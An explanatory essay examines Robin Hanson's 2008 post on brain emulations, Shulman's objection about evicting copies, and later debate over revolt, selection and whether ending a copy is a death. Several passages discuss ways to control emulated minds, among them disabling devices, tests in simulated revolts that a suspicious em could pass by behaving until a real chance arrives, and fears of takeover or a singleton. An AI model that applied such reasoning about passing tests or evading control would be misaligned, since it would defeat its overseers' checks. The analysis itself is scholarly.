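# "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap": Robin Hanson on ending copies of emulated minds

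## What Hanson's post says and what it was answering

"When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" is a blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on *Overcoming Bias* on 24 November 2008. It is about brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would. Hanson expected a world with ems to fill up with cheap copies of a few people. He thought most copies would earn just enough to keep running, and many would no longer earn even that when their skills went out of date. The day before the post, the researcher Carl Shulman had objected that such a world would need millions of ems to submit to being killed. Hanson answered that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted death on a large scale, and that ems could too.

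The exchange was a tangent in a longer debate between Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about "foom", the idea that one project's machine intelligence might very quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, collected the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

In the post, Hanson makes a claim about what ems would accept. This is separate from whether ending a copy counts as a death at all, on which he took a position in later work, and from whether a world of many short-lived copies would be a good one. People quoting the title can easily confuse these questions, so the wording of the post matters more than usual.

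### The em scenario

The scenario goes back to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called ems "uploads". He imagined that researchers would learn how the small units of a brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) behave long before they understood how the whole brain produces thought. They could then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of each unit, and run a model of it on a computer. He compared this to moving a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the largest brain map so far, which covers some 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, compared with 86 billion neurons in a human brain. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists worm models that reproduce specific behaviours, whole-brain fly models that reproduce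 known circuit dynamics, and simulations approaching human scale with simplified biophysics.

Ems are economically strange because they can be copied. A copy and its original are identical at first, then drift apart as their experiences differ. Hanson considered an em contract lawyer who has no particular feelings about there being more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are comfortably above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

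The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage has dropped to the lowest she would accept. If even a few ems think this way, wages across the trade fall to near the lowest that any one capable lawyer among them will accept, most of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large part of the profession. Human populations cannot grow like this because children take years to raise and educate. A copied lawyer can start work at once, so the main limits are how fast factories can make hardware and who will pay for it.

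Hanson thought wages could fall to subsistence level, which only just covers the cost of staying alive (for an em, mainly hardware rent). He conceded that few people today who would make productive ems would work for so little, but he did not expect today's values to last. Ems who would work for little, and who valued life even when it was hard, would make the most copies. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with "extreme and pliable values", since they would be the best credit risks. Total wealth would meanwhile rise, so a human with no hope of a wage could still grow richer by owning shares in the firms that lent to ems.

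Hanson returned to the scenario on 22 November 2008 in "Emulations Go Foom", where he asked whether the first team to build an emulation could take over the world. He thought it could not, because dozens of groups would try once a one-in-a-hundred chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, information would leak between them, and the leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead. He called the emulations "bots" in the post and suggested "ems" in the comments, where Yudkowsky started using the word.

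Much of the early discussion under the post was about slavery, and Hanson responded by adding a passage from one of his articles. In it, he had argued that unless governments harshly enforced a worldwide ban, huge numbers of poor emulations would exist, and only their legal status would be in doubt. They might be illegals, slaves, free minds who rent their bodies and face "eviction" if they cannot pay, or free minds in debt who face "repossession". He thought his conclusions did not much depend on which of these was more common, though he told Yudkowsky that he preferred free emulations who rent or borrow their bodies. Shulman took up this preferred version and used the word "evicting", in quotation marks, in his title.

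### Shulman's Alices and Bobs

In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", posted on 23 November, Shulman accepts Hanson's economics and draws further conclusions from it. Hardware goes to whoever can pay most for it. If one clan (all the copies that descend from one scanned person) is even slightly more productive than another, it will keep outbidding the other for machines until it has taken over that line of work.

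Training makes the turnover faster. One em can learn a new programming language and then be copied a million times, which is less wasteful than teaching a million copies separately. Ems living at subsistence cannot spare thousands of hours to study, so an investor pays for one of them to do it and collects interest from the graduates, who displace their untrained peers. Because ems can study at very high speed, even a modest change in the market could set off another round of training and displacement. Most ems would therefore be poor and have good reason to expect their incomes to soon fall below what they need to stay alive.

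Shulman's example is a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all specialists in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, who already know the new language, offer to do the same work for less. The Alices can see that Google will soon evict them, which Shulman describes as the genocide of a close-knit group of millions. He asks, "Will they peacefully comply with that procedure?" or will they use politics, violence or any other means to get enough capital to go on existing? They would have plenty of allies, because most other ems could expect the same treatment before long.

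The word "genocide" and the description of eviction as being "legally killed" for debt are both Shulman's. He uses them in an argument about enforcement and does not set out to prove that the killing is wrong. He asks how biological humans could keep their wealth when the people they are evicting outnumber them and may control the weapons. He answers that they could do so only if whole clans reliably went along with their own destruction, and adds that anyone with that much control over ems could also use them to take over the world.

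Hanson also quotes and answers a remark Yudkowsky made under "Emulations Go Foom". Yudkowsky had written that a huge population of fast, clever ems with ordinary human drives would not accept being "milked and traded around", and that the idea that they would did not seem "historically realistic". This helps explain why Hanson's answer the next day relied so heavily on history.

### Hanson's reply

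Hanson thanks Shulman for engaging with the scenario and then turns to history. Hunters could not see how a farming life would work, and farmers could not see how an industrial one would. Each new way of life at first seemed "immoral and repugnant" to people brought up in the old one, whose laws and customs usually resisted it. The few groups that adopted it did so well that the rest eventually converted or gave way. Hanson argues that people's repugnance was a poor guide to what happened next, though he does not claim it was mistaken. He invites the reader to treat present-day feelings about the Alices in the same way.

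He then quotes Shulman's case at length. He denies that ems would need to be "pathologically obedient" for the scenario to work, or that the scenario clearly leads to a totalitarian world government. The rest of the post supports both denials, the first more than the second.

Hanson supports the first claim in the passage that gives the post its name. Taking "the long view of human behavior", he writes that people with an ordinary range of personalities have accepted terrible things when they lived in poor cultures that supported such things. His list includes genocide, mass slavery, the killing of slaves and old people who could no longer work, the starvation of the poor, and vast inequalities of wealth and power. He adds that the great majority of these cultures were not totalitarian, and that they had many ways of getting people to accept death when "their time has come". He writes, "When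 life is cheap, death is cheap as well." He grants that our own culture sees things differently, but says that "being rich we can afford luxurious attitudes".

Hanson's whole historical argument takes up one paragraph, in which he names no society, period or study. His claim is limited to ordinary personalities *in a supporting poor culture*. It does not obviously cover people with present-day attitudes who were scanned tomorrow and told that they had a week left. In the 1994 essay he described a process that might produce the right sort of culture, with lenders and selection favouring ems who valued a hard life, but he does not describe one in the 2008 post.

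In the next paragraph, Hanson turns to practical matters and partly concedes Shulman's point. People who lend bodies to ems would foresee the danger of revolt. If the ems were not slaves, these owners "might have to guarantee" the minimum retirement that ems demanded before signing for a new body. Hanson suggests this could be immortality in a cheap virtual reality running at low speed. An em that retired on those terms would lose its job and most of its speed but keep running. The Alices would therefore have some bargaining power for a moment, and eviction need not kill them.

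Hanson takes most of this back in the next sentence, where he says that an em culture that avoided giving such guarantees and still had few revolts "should have a substantial competitive advantage". As with the farmers, the logic is that whichever arrangement costs less tends to spread. He lists six ways of keeping revolts rare without slavery, admits that he does not know which would work best, and bets that something will.

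### What the post leaves out

Hanson never denies in the post that an evicted em dies. Shulman had called the eviction of the Alices genocide, and Hanson does not dispute the word. He puts genocide first on his own list of things that people have accepted. He also calls it death in the title, claiming only that it is cheap.

Hanson had described the ending of a copy more softly in 1994, when he imagined one that is made for a risky venture, runs out of money and has to be "evicted" from its brain and body. He wrote that many people would dislike the prospect of such a "death" (the quotation marks are his). Others might think it not much worse than forgetting what happened at a party because they had been too drunk, since "they" would lose only their experiences since the last copying. He expected evolution to favour the second group. This was a forecast of what ems would come to feel, and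 he did not say they would be right. The comparison also fits Shulman's example poorly, because the drinker wakes up the next morning, while millions of Alices face eviction at about the same time.

Hanson says in the post that such a world could work and that competition would favour it, but he does not openly defend it or say that it ought to come about. Yudkowsky had already pressed him on this in a comment under "Emulations Go Foom", about an earlier stage of the story. Hanson had written there that developers would try many shortcuts to make their emulation cheaper, checking each time that it stayed sane. Yudkowsky called this process completely unethical. He accepted that predicting something is different from advocating it, but thought that an economist should at least mention it when a company's supposed course of action involves "torture and murder".

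Hanson replied that people were reading ethics into his wording and that he "wasn't trying to make any ethical claims". In the same comment, he said he did not find it obviously unethical to try such shortcuts on a willing em or on oneself. This is a modest ethical claim, and it answers only part of the charge, because a failed shortcut might produce a damaged mind that had never volunteered.

Hanson had made this disclaimer before. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario of Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two argued over that description by email in 2006. Hanson answered that the essay was "mainly a positive, not a normative analysis", meaning that it was chiefly about what would happen and only in passing about what should. He added that, so far as he took sides, he sided with the uploads, who were poorer. This is a fair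 account of the essay, but the word "mainly" matters, because he had also urged politicians there to tax uploads rather than forbid them, on the ground that almost everyone could be better off. The 2008 post gives no such advice, but its vocabulary is slanted. Calling an objection to mass killing a "luxurious" attitude suggests that people would drop the objection if holding it left them worse off, so a reader could understandably take the post as more than a forecast.

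### Who replied, and how readers took the line

The 2013 volume prints seven comments under the post, four by Shulman and three by Hanson. Yudkowsky's name appears on one of these pages, but only as a running header. The volume prints a selection of the comments and refers readers to the original thread for the rest, so we can't tell from it who else commented. It does show that the "torture and murder" remark belongs to the earlier post and was not a response to this one. Yudkowsky's next post, on 25 November, continued a separate series about why machine intelligence might improve in sudden jumps.

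In the printed comments, Shulman mostly returns to the question of control and asks what odds Hanson would give to a secret government project using such methods to rule the world. Hanson comes closest to defending the scenario in these comments, not in the post, when he remarks that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all.

Four years later the forum LessWrong reran the debate one post at a time, with a short summary of each. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*, summarized Shulman's case as a warning that evicted ems would "likely not be pleased" and could be dangerous to humans, leaving out the word "genocide". The word does appear in the summary of Hanson's answer. According to *[SEQ RERUN] When Life is Cheap, Death is Cheap*, human cultures have adapted to being the victims of genocide, and ems would probably do the same.

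This summary is close to what Hanson wrote, but firmer in two places. It omits his condition about a supporting poor culture. It also says it was the victims who adapted, whereas Hanson said only that ordinary people "accepted" these things, which could equally describe the killers or the neighbours.

Another LessWrong reader quoted the title line in a discussion of how safe uploading would be. The reader found Hanson's economics convincing and took the line to describe a horrifying future, in which vast numbers of ems toil for the bare minimum until they become slightly obsolete and are wiped out, and recessions kill them as failed harvests killed peasants. Neither reader thought Hanson was saying that evicted ems would survive in some other copy.

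## Would emulations accept being ended?

Hanson does not set his forecast out as a formal argument, but it has four premises.

1. People of ordinary temperament have accepted death on a large scale where they lived in a poor culture that supported it.
2. Ems are copies of such people, so they could accept it too.
3. Em cultures that avoid promising workers a costly retirement, and still have few revolts, outcompete the cultures that make such promises.
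4. Cultures that outcompete the rest spread, as farming and industry did, even if most people find them repugnant at first.

The first two premises are about whether acceptance is possible, and the last two are about whether it would become common. The third depends on ems rarely revolting, since otherwise a culture wouldn't gain by refusing them retirement guarantees. Shulman and Hanson disagree about whether ems would revolt. Competition can spread a way of preventing revolt once somebody has found one, but that isn't evidence that one exists.

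The third premise also depends on what retirement costs. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book-length account of the scenario. If running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, an em with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of that speed for ten cents a year, which is the interest on its savings at 1%. It could do this indefinitely, though it would experience only about one week every twenty years. On these figures an owner could guarantee a worker's retirement for $10, or about five weeks' hardware rent at normal speed. Even this might be too much, since Shulman expected very small cost differences to decide which ems get the hardware, but the forecast of mass eviction would then depend on a very small expense. Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* suggests looking for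 the smallest change in Hanson's assumptions that would "make lives precious", and the price of retirement seems a good place to start.

### Why copies become obsolete together

Ems would face eviction in large groups because of how they learn. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of an em's hardware, plus the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Spreading the training cost across copies would account for most of the fall in wages.

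Suppose a course in a new programming language costs $100,000. An owner who trains one em and then copies it a million times spends ten cents per copy. Teaching the same course separately to a million existing Alices would cost $100 billion. An existing Alice who paid for her own retraining could not match the price of a rival whose training cost ten cents. Since every Alice has the same skills, a single change in demand makes all of them obsolete at once.

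Replacing the Alices with Bobs ends copies, but it doesn't necessarily end the Alice clan. The owner could just as well spend the $100,000 on retraining one Alice and make a million copies of her. The old Alices would still lose their hardware, but there would be as many Alices as before. The clan loses its place only if the Bobs are cheaper to train or better at the job. Shulman tends to conflate ending copies with ending a clan when he writes of whole "lineages" submitting to genocide.

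The difference affects the risk of revolt, because a clan with a future has something to lose. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse an upload a loan if any other copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. An Alice who resisted eviction could then ruin the prospects of the retrained Alices. Whether that would stop her depends on how much she cares about them, and perhaps on whether she thinks of them as herself.

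### Six ways to avoid revolt

Hanson relied on more than ems accepting being ended. His post, as printed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, lists six ways to keep revolts rare without slavery, and several of them could work even on ems who hated what was happening to them.

One option is to build a device into em bodies that can track and disable them, like the LoJack units that help police find stolen cars. This assumes that ems cannot tamper with the device, although ems would probably do most of the work to design and maintain it. It also assumes that whoever operates the device stays loyal to the owner.

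Owners could also replace ems with better versions gradually, so that those facing eviction do not all have the chance to rebel at the same time. This works only if the remaining copies do not act on what they have seen happen to the first few thousand, and if the owner can accept the delay when a competitor might replace everyone overnight.

A third idea is to keep copies that will become obsolete at the same time off neighbouring hardware, which assumes that distance makes plotting harder. This has some merit, since fast ems would notice communication delays even across a city, as Hanson pointed out in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a 2016 reply to his fellow economist Bryan Caplan. But people have organised revolts by letter, and plotters can tolerate longer delays than people in conversation can.

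Hanson would also prefer clans whose copies have trained in several ways, so that the clan survives if any one skill becomes obsolete. He assumes that an Alice about to be evicted takes some comfort in knowing that other Alices will survive, and that one clan can compete with specialists in several trades.

Hanson's fifth suggestion is to train ems with no history of revolting, even in virtual-reality simulations of a revolt. That works only if ems cannot tell the simulation from a real revolt, because an em that suspects a test has good reason to behave well until a real opportunity arrives.

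Finally, other copies of the same mind could own the hardware and "pull the plug" themselves. This requires the evicted Alice to trust the owning Alice enough not to resist, and the owning Alice not to be too loyal to evict her. Hanson himself had doubted that copies would cooperate. When Shulman suggested that they could form powerful cartels, Hanson asked whether he had ever watched twins fight.

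Owners could combine these methods, and Hanson needs only some combination to work. But that combination would have to work very reliably, because a single revolt by the right ems could dispossess the owners.

### Did the victims accept it?

Hanson's first premise depends on the word "accepted", which he applies to very different things. Some old people in poor societies plausibly went along with customs that shortened their lives, having seen their own parents do the same. Victims of genocide or slavery are much less likely to have accepted their fate in that sense, since mostly other people overpowered them.

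*The Future of Slavery*, a literature review Hanson wrote during his 2016 argument with Caplan, says that owners usually threatened pain, and often inflicted it, to force slaves to do things they disliked. Owners would have had little need for this if slaves had accepted their condition. Hanson's 1994 essay had already listed slaves among the groups that have rebelled, along with ethnic minorities and sharply segregated economic classes.

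A well-known historical study bears indirectly on the forecast. According to an Econlib article on slavery, Conrad and Meyer found in 1958 that slavery in the American South before the Civil War was profitable for the average owner. After a long debate, economic historians put the average return at 8 to 10%, comparable to the return on other capital. They calculated such figures by subtracting the cost of subsistence, maintenance and management from a slave's output. The study did not measure what slaves thought, but it does show that a system can be profitable without the consent of the people it exploits, provided that forcing them costs little enough.

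The number of ems who would have to be forced also matters, since they would vastly outnumber their owners. Hanson had estimated that slaves were about 10% of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected him in a blog post, *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, with state figures ranging from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. The correction slightly supports the forecast, because a free minority in South Carolina kept control of an enslaved majority, but it doesn't support the claim that ems would accept being ended.

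The history therefore supports a weaker premise than Hanson's, namely that very many people have been unable to prevent their own enslavement or death. That might be enough for his forecast if the owners of em hardware had a similar advantage in force. Shulman mainly argues that they would either lack this advantage or have far too much of it.

### Shulman's dilemma

Shulman thinks a group's capacity for political or violent action often depends more on its numbers, abilities and access to weapons than on who legally owns what. On that view, owners could keep their property only if they could reliably make ems obey, either by coercion or by controlling what ems want.

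If owners have no such method, the ems will probably seize the owners' property. If they do have one, a government or company with an early lead can use it to raise an obedient em army and set up a singleton, meaning a single global power with no effective rival. Neither case produces the world Hanson describes, in which many owners compete and evicted ems don't resist.

Even a small risk of expropriation in each generation of ems could add up quickly. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan calculates that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance over a single human year would be around 40%, because ems would live through millennia in that year, or roughly a hundred generations. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he adds that within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity, creating the conditions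 for "plausibly genocidal" conflict with humans. Caplan himself did not expect this, because he thought humans would select ems for docility. He was working out what followed from Hanson's picture of ems as more or less ordinary people.

Hanson answered the other half of the dilemma in the comments in the 2013 volume. He said that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether job candidates have a peaceful work history. Neither practice seemed to him "remotely sufficient to induce a totalitarian world regime". He compared Shulman's worry to the fear that weaker internet privacy would turn the United States totalitarian.

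Shulman had agreed that Hanson's six methods could work, but said that if they did, somebody would have very powerful tools of control. He also said that a singleton need not be totalitarian. In the past, he argued, competition between states had stopped anyone from holding back more efficient ways of life, but a leading power with ems might be able to. When Hanson asked for the model behind this, Shulman said that he had one but that explaining it would take several posts.

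*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A government could test an emulation's loyalty exhaustively, save its state, and staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies. Each copy would work for a short period and then be replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, so its loyalties would have no time to drift. Every other resident might have a copy assigned to watch them. Shulman thought a state could use this power to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent tyranny.

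Hanson's comparison with car repossession seems weak to me, because most people keep their cars and the officer who enforces the court order does not expect to lose their own. In the em world, nearly everyone expects to be ended, including the police. But Shulman's second possibility also requires somebody to be far enough ahead to disarm every rival, because a thousand owners who each control their own ems do not amount to one ruler. Hanson doubted that any project would have that kind of lead.

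### Would ems sit still?

Yudkowsky had said earlier that ems would not accept being traded around. He could not see them "sitting still for this for more than a week" of human time, which is about nineteen years for ems running a thousand times faster than people.

Hanson asked in response whether Yudkowsky really could not imagine a very unequal world in which the poor did not immediately exterminate the rich, or whether he thought this happened only when the poor thought faster. Shulman replied that most genocides of the last hundred years had involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority, which is what biological humans would be. He added that ems could leave humans with too little to live on without killing anyone, by voting to share wealth equally, as modern societies do to some extent.

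Hanson is right that great inequality often lasts for a long time without a massacre. But tolerating a rich neighbour is different from agreeing to die when the rent is due. Hanson's 1994 essay gives a better answer. It observes that many groups could seize power if they coordinated, but they hardly ever do. Short people do not kill tall people, partly because they have tall friends and partly because they would not know who might be next. He therefore advised integrating uploads into society as fully as possible, and warned against treating them as property. But a million copies of Alice who live together, do the same job and face eviction on the same day look much more like the segregated groups that he said do rebel.

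### Selection and threats

Another argument for acceptance is based on selection rather than history. Alexander reports Hanson's prediction that ems will be unusually relaxed about the deletion of copies, and says that it is "almost irrelevant" whether they are right to be. At least some ems will feel this way, and they are the ones who will volunteer for short jobs that end with the copy's deletion. Employers will make more copies of them and fewer of everyone else. This develops Hanson's 1994 suggestion that evolution would favour uploads who did not much mind eviction. A copy starts with exactly the attitudes of its original, so a very rare temperament could become the usual one after a few rounds of copying.

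In his 2010 paper, Shulman explains why ems willing to be deleted would outcompete those who were not. An employer could save an em at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An employer could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Ems who cared mainly about themselves would try to escape, and would lose their hardware to clans whose members did not. The willing ems could have different reasons for accepting deletion. Shulman imagines a soldier who would give her life for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

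This works better for an hour-long copy than for the Alices, who have had whole careers since they were copied and may no longer feel as they did then. Shulman's remedy for such drift is to end copies early, which doesn't help an owner who wants experienced specialists. The first ems would also have the attitudes of people alive today, so owners would have to deal with those attitudes until selection changed them.

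Caplan thought that owners would not need to wait for willing workers, because they could use threats. Hanson argued that employers today rarely use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers. Caplan answered on Econlib that employers rarely use it because free workers can quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. Past slave owners also had to offer rewards, Caplan said, because they did not know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of his workforce.

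Em owners would have better information about how well their ems can perform. Caplan (2016) suggests making a few dozen copies, giving them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and then holding every other copy to the standard they reach, with torture for those that fall short. He also expects owners to breed ems for docility, which would make organised rebellion unlikely.

Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was not known for its productivity. Caplan answered that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. Hanson also said that he had found no research in which tortured or "robot-like" workers did best in modern jobs. In *Caplan Debate Status* he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, questioned whether owners could monitor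 ems closely. A human who checked on ordinary ems once a day would leave them alone for three or four of their years at a time. Owners would need em managers, who might well sympathise with the workers.

I think the Soviet example supports Caplan less than he believes, because it concerns one project with an unusually clear goal. His threats are also in tension with the selection argument. The threat of death works only on an em that minds dying. If fear of death makes ems productive, owners will want to copy ems who fear it strongly, and those ems are the most likely to resist eviction. If owners select ems who do not mind dying, they will have to use pain or rewards instead. Alexander describes one way to avoid this problem, in which employers directly control the reward centres of their workers' brains. An em in that position might never want anything except to do its job, but it would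 be odd to say that it had accepted anything.

The selection argument therefore replaces Hanson's historical premise rather than supporting it. He had claimed that an ordinary range of people could accept mass death in the right culture. If most ems descend from a few people with very unusual attitudes, it hardly matters what ordinary people once accepted. I think selection is the stronger argument, because it needs only a few willing people and an employer who gains by copying them. But Hanson had told Shulman that his scenario did not require "pathologically obedient" personalities, and ems selected over many rounds to let their owners end them nearly fit that description. Shulman would also expect a government to choose such ems for its army.

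## Is ending a copy a death?

Ems might accept being ended because selection had made them indifferent to it, but they could still be mistaken about what they were losing. Hanson calls eviction death in his 2008 post, but he took a softer view in his later writing about "spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and that end or retire when it is done.

Spurs, which are short-lived copies of ems, do most of the work in the economy that Hanson (2016) describes in *The Age of Em*. A typical spur splits off at the start of a working day and is gone by the end of it, and many spur tasks take only about an hour of the em's own time. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the em that a spur split from learns nothing from the work. Ems see the spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember" and do not consider its end a death.

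Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon em who sleeps for a single night. Each copy remembers that good night's sleep, operates until it starts to tire, finishes the patient on the table and is deleted without sleeping again. A fresh copy of the rested surgeon then takes over.

Hanson's 1994 essay compared losing a copy to forgetting a party after drinking too much, and he returned to the comparison in "Is Forgotten Party Death?". Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, refers readers to that later essay if they doubt that going to sleep and not waking up could feel like handing over to another version of oneself.

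*The Age of Em* describes what ems would believe but leaves open whether they would be right. R. Michael Perry quotes two relevant passages in Alcor's *The Age of EM* (2017), an issue of the cryonics organisation's magazine about Hanson's book. In one, Hanson says that identity and consciousness play little role in the sciences he relies on, so he will say little more about them. In the other, he writes that ems "fear much less the death of the particular copy that they now are", using the word that ems supposedly avoid. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind, and builds the whole book on the assumption that ems are as human as we are. If they are, Hanson can't defend ending spurs by denying that a spur is someone who can die.

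### "I just got smaller"

Hanson was blunter about his own view in a conversation that Caplan recounted on Econlib in 2009. They were discussing cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and Hanson said that a sufficiently accurate upload of his brain would be him. When Caplan asked whether he would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then blew off his biological head with a shotgun, Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller."

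On this view, a person can be spread over several bodies, and destroying one body removes part of the person. When Caplan objected, Hanson said it all depended on what you choose to define as you. Caplan asked why Hanson didn't simply identify with his Y chromosome or his writings, which would last longer and cost less than cryonics. Hanson said there were limits to what one could choose to identify with.

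In Caplan's account, Hanson doesn't say what sets those limits, though they matter a great deal. If identity is partly a matter of choice, it isn't clear why the original's choice should decide the spur's identity. A spur that came to identify only with itself would lose everything when it ended, even if its original had thought otherwise. Ems selected for identifying with their clans might never face this problem, but an em with ordinary attitudes could.

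People can also accept that an upload would be them without accepting that copies are expendable. In the Alcor issue, Perry writes that an em of someone who had died would in effect continue that person's life, but he finds the expendability of spurs especially unsettling because each would briefly function as an independent person. Max More, then Alcor's chief executive, reprinted his 1991 column arguing that full duplicates should have all the same rights as the original once they had settled how to divide the property. Hanson's reply to Perry in the same issue deals with wages and population growth and does not discuss the erased spurs.

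It is unclear how common Hanson's view is, even among people who have signed up for cryonics. Caplan thought Hanson was perfectly typical, but gave no figures. Ben Best, president of the Cryonics Institute, replied under the Econlib post, also without figures, that only a small minority of cryonicists wanted uploading and that most hoped to get their biological bodies and brains back.

### The drinker wakes up

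The argument from forgetting is roughly that the end of a spur is not a death. When a spur ends after an hour, its clan loses only an hour's memory, and on this argument that is no more a death than when someone loses an hour's memory after a party.

Few people would dispute the first step. The second measures only the loss to the clan, but the spur also has something to lose. The drinker wakes up the next morning and goes on living, while the spur does not. Another em with almost all of the spur's memories carries on, but it would have done so even if the spur had been left running.

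A reader of Hanson's blog offered a good defence of the comparison. Suppose someone perfectly erases the last hour of an em's memory. For software, this is the same as deleting the em and restarting it from a backup made an hour ago. That is very like making a spur and ending it after an hour, except that the backup runs after that hour instead of during it. Anyone who thinks that ending the spur is killing, but erasing the memory isn't, has to say which of these steps makes the difference.

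Someone who thinks that the spur dies has two answers, both uncomfortable. One is that restarting from a backup is also a death, so perfect forgetting must be a death for an em too. The other is that ending a copy is a death only if both copies have run at once, because there were then two subjects and now there is one. This seems more natural, but it makes the spur's death depend on whether another computer was switched on at nine o'clock or at ten, even though the spur's own hour could be exactly the same either way.

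The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some sleeping pills leave people awake for a while but unable to remember that time the next day. If Parfit made an important decision during that time, he would have to leave himself a letter about it, as though writing to somebody else. His example supports Hanson's comparison but makes it less comforting. Forgetting may resemble ending a copy because the person in the forgotten period is already somewhat cut off from the future.

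Parfit did not think it was very bad to die while a replica lives on. In his view, what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, character and intention that link a person to later selves, and these links can be stronger or weaker. He imagined a machine that creates a replica of him on Mars but damages his heart, so that he will die on Earth within days. He thought this prospect was about as good as ordinary survival, since the replica would love his family and finish his book. The man on Earth still dies, so Parfit's view does not fully support Hanson's conclusion. It implies that ending a spur is a death, but an unusually unimportant one.

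The main rival view is that each running copy is a separate subject. One commenter under Caplan's Econlib post argued that an exact clone would have its own inner experience from the start, and that neither it nor the original would volunteer to die. Another imagined waking up in the laboratory of a mad scientist who plans to kill you and give your life to a clone with all your memories. The clone's existence would be no comfort, and might make things worse. The prediction about volunteering could fail for ems if employers keep copying those who volunteer. But it is hard to deny that one copy can be in pain while another feels nothing, and that ending a copy stops experiences that no other copy was having.

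*My attitude towards death*, an online essay, treats duplicates as strong evidence against the common belief that a single thread of experience makes up the self, so that a person survives if the thread continues and dies if it breaks. When someone is duplicated, the thread seems to continue equally well in two places. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know before the copying which copy they will be, but less of a problem for the spur an hour later, when the two threads have separated and one is about to stop.

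Holden Karnofsky, in *What counts as death*, goes further and says that his past and future selves are, in a deep sense, other people. Other Holdens constantly replace him, and he cares about them. He would be content for someone to vaporise him and create a copy elsewhere, which he would regard as teleporting. Ending a spur differs from this because no new em starts when the spur stops, as the original has been running all along.

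Whether ending a spur counts as a death may be only a question about a word. Another commenter on Econlib argued that once we know which experiences happen and when, nothing is left to be confused about. Both sides can agree that the spur has an hour of experience and then stops, while its original goes on. They would still have to decide whether an employer may end a spur that has started to object.

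One safeguard is to ask the spur before deleting it. This is harder in one use Hanson proposes, in which two ems each put a spur into a "safe" to compare secrets, and only one bit of information comes out. From that bit, the original learns whether it would agree if it knew what the other em knows. A spur that changed its mind about dying could not tell anyone outside. It would also have had time to notice that its original was counting on its destruction, which might well affect how closely it identified with the original.

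### A thousand copies for an hour

A LessWrong commenter who broadly agreed with Parfit planned to earn more than a single em's wage by making a thousand copies, having them all work for an hour, and then deleting all but one at random. The remaining copy would have a thousand hours' pay and remember working for one hour. The other 999 would have lost only memories that they would probably have forgotten anyway. After a few rounds, the commenter expected to feel intuitively confident of surviving.

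That confidence would develop whether or not it was justified. After ten rounds, 9,990 copies would have ended, and the one left would remember surviving all ten. If the copies are separate subjects, each had only a one in a thousand chance of surviving the round it worked in. The survivor's record is therefore no evidence about whether the procedure kills people, but it might explain how a whole society of ems could become sure that the procedure doesn't.

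Slate Star Codex describes a similar arrangement for retirement, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one, chosen at random, disappear. A thousand ems with $10 each could retire separately at a thousandth of normal speed, or they could pool the money to run one of them at full speed indefinitely. The total amount of experience is the same either way.

Ems who really thought of a copy's end as forgetting might prefer the pool, since the survivor could keep up with the world. On the separate-subject view, 999 ems would be dying so that one could live faster. Ending a copy is also less like forgetting here than in the commenter's plan, because retired copies may have spent a whole career apart.

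### Five ways for a copy to end

Whether ending a copy counts as a death can depend heavily on how long ago the copy was made. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that deleting a copy is at worst like damaging property if a duplicate survives. The table compares several cases under his suggestion, Parfit's view, and the view that each running copy is a separate subject.

| What happens | Parfit | Separate subjects | Aaronson |
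|---|---|---|---|
| Someone erases an exact duplicate before it runs | No loss | Nobody has begun to live, so nobody dies | At worst property damage |
| A spur ends after an hour | An hour's memories and intentions are lost | A death | Property damage, if the original still counts as a duplicate |
| A copy ends after years apart | A large loss, which grows with the years | A death | No duplicate survives, so the suggestion does not apply |
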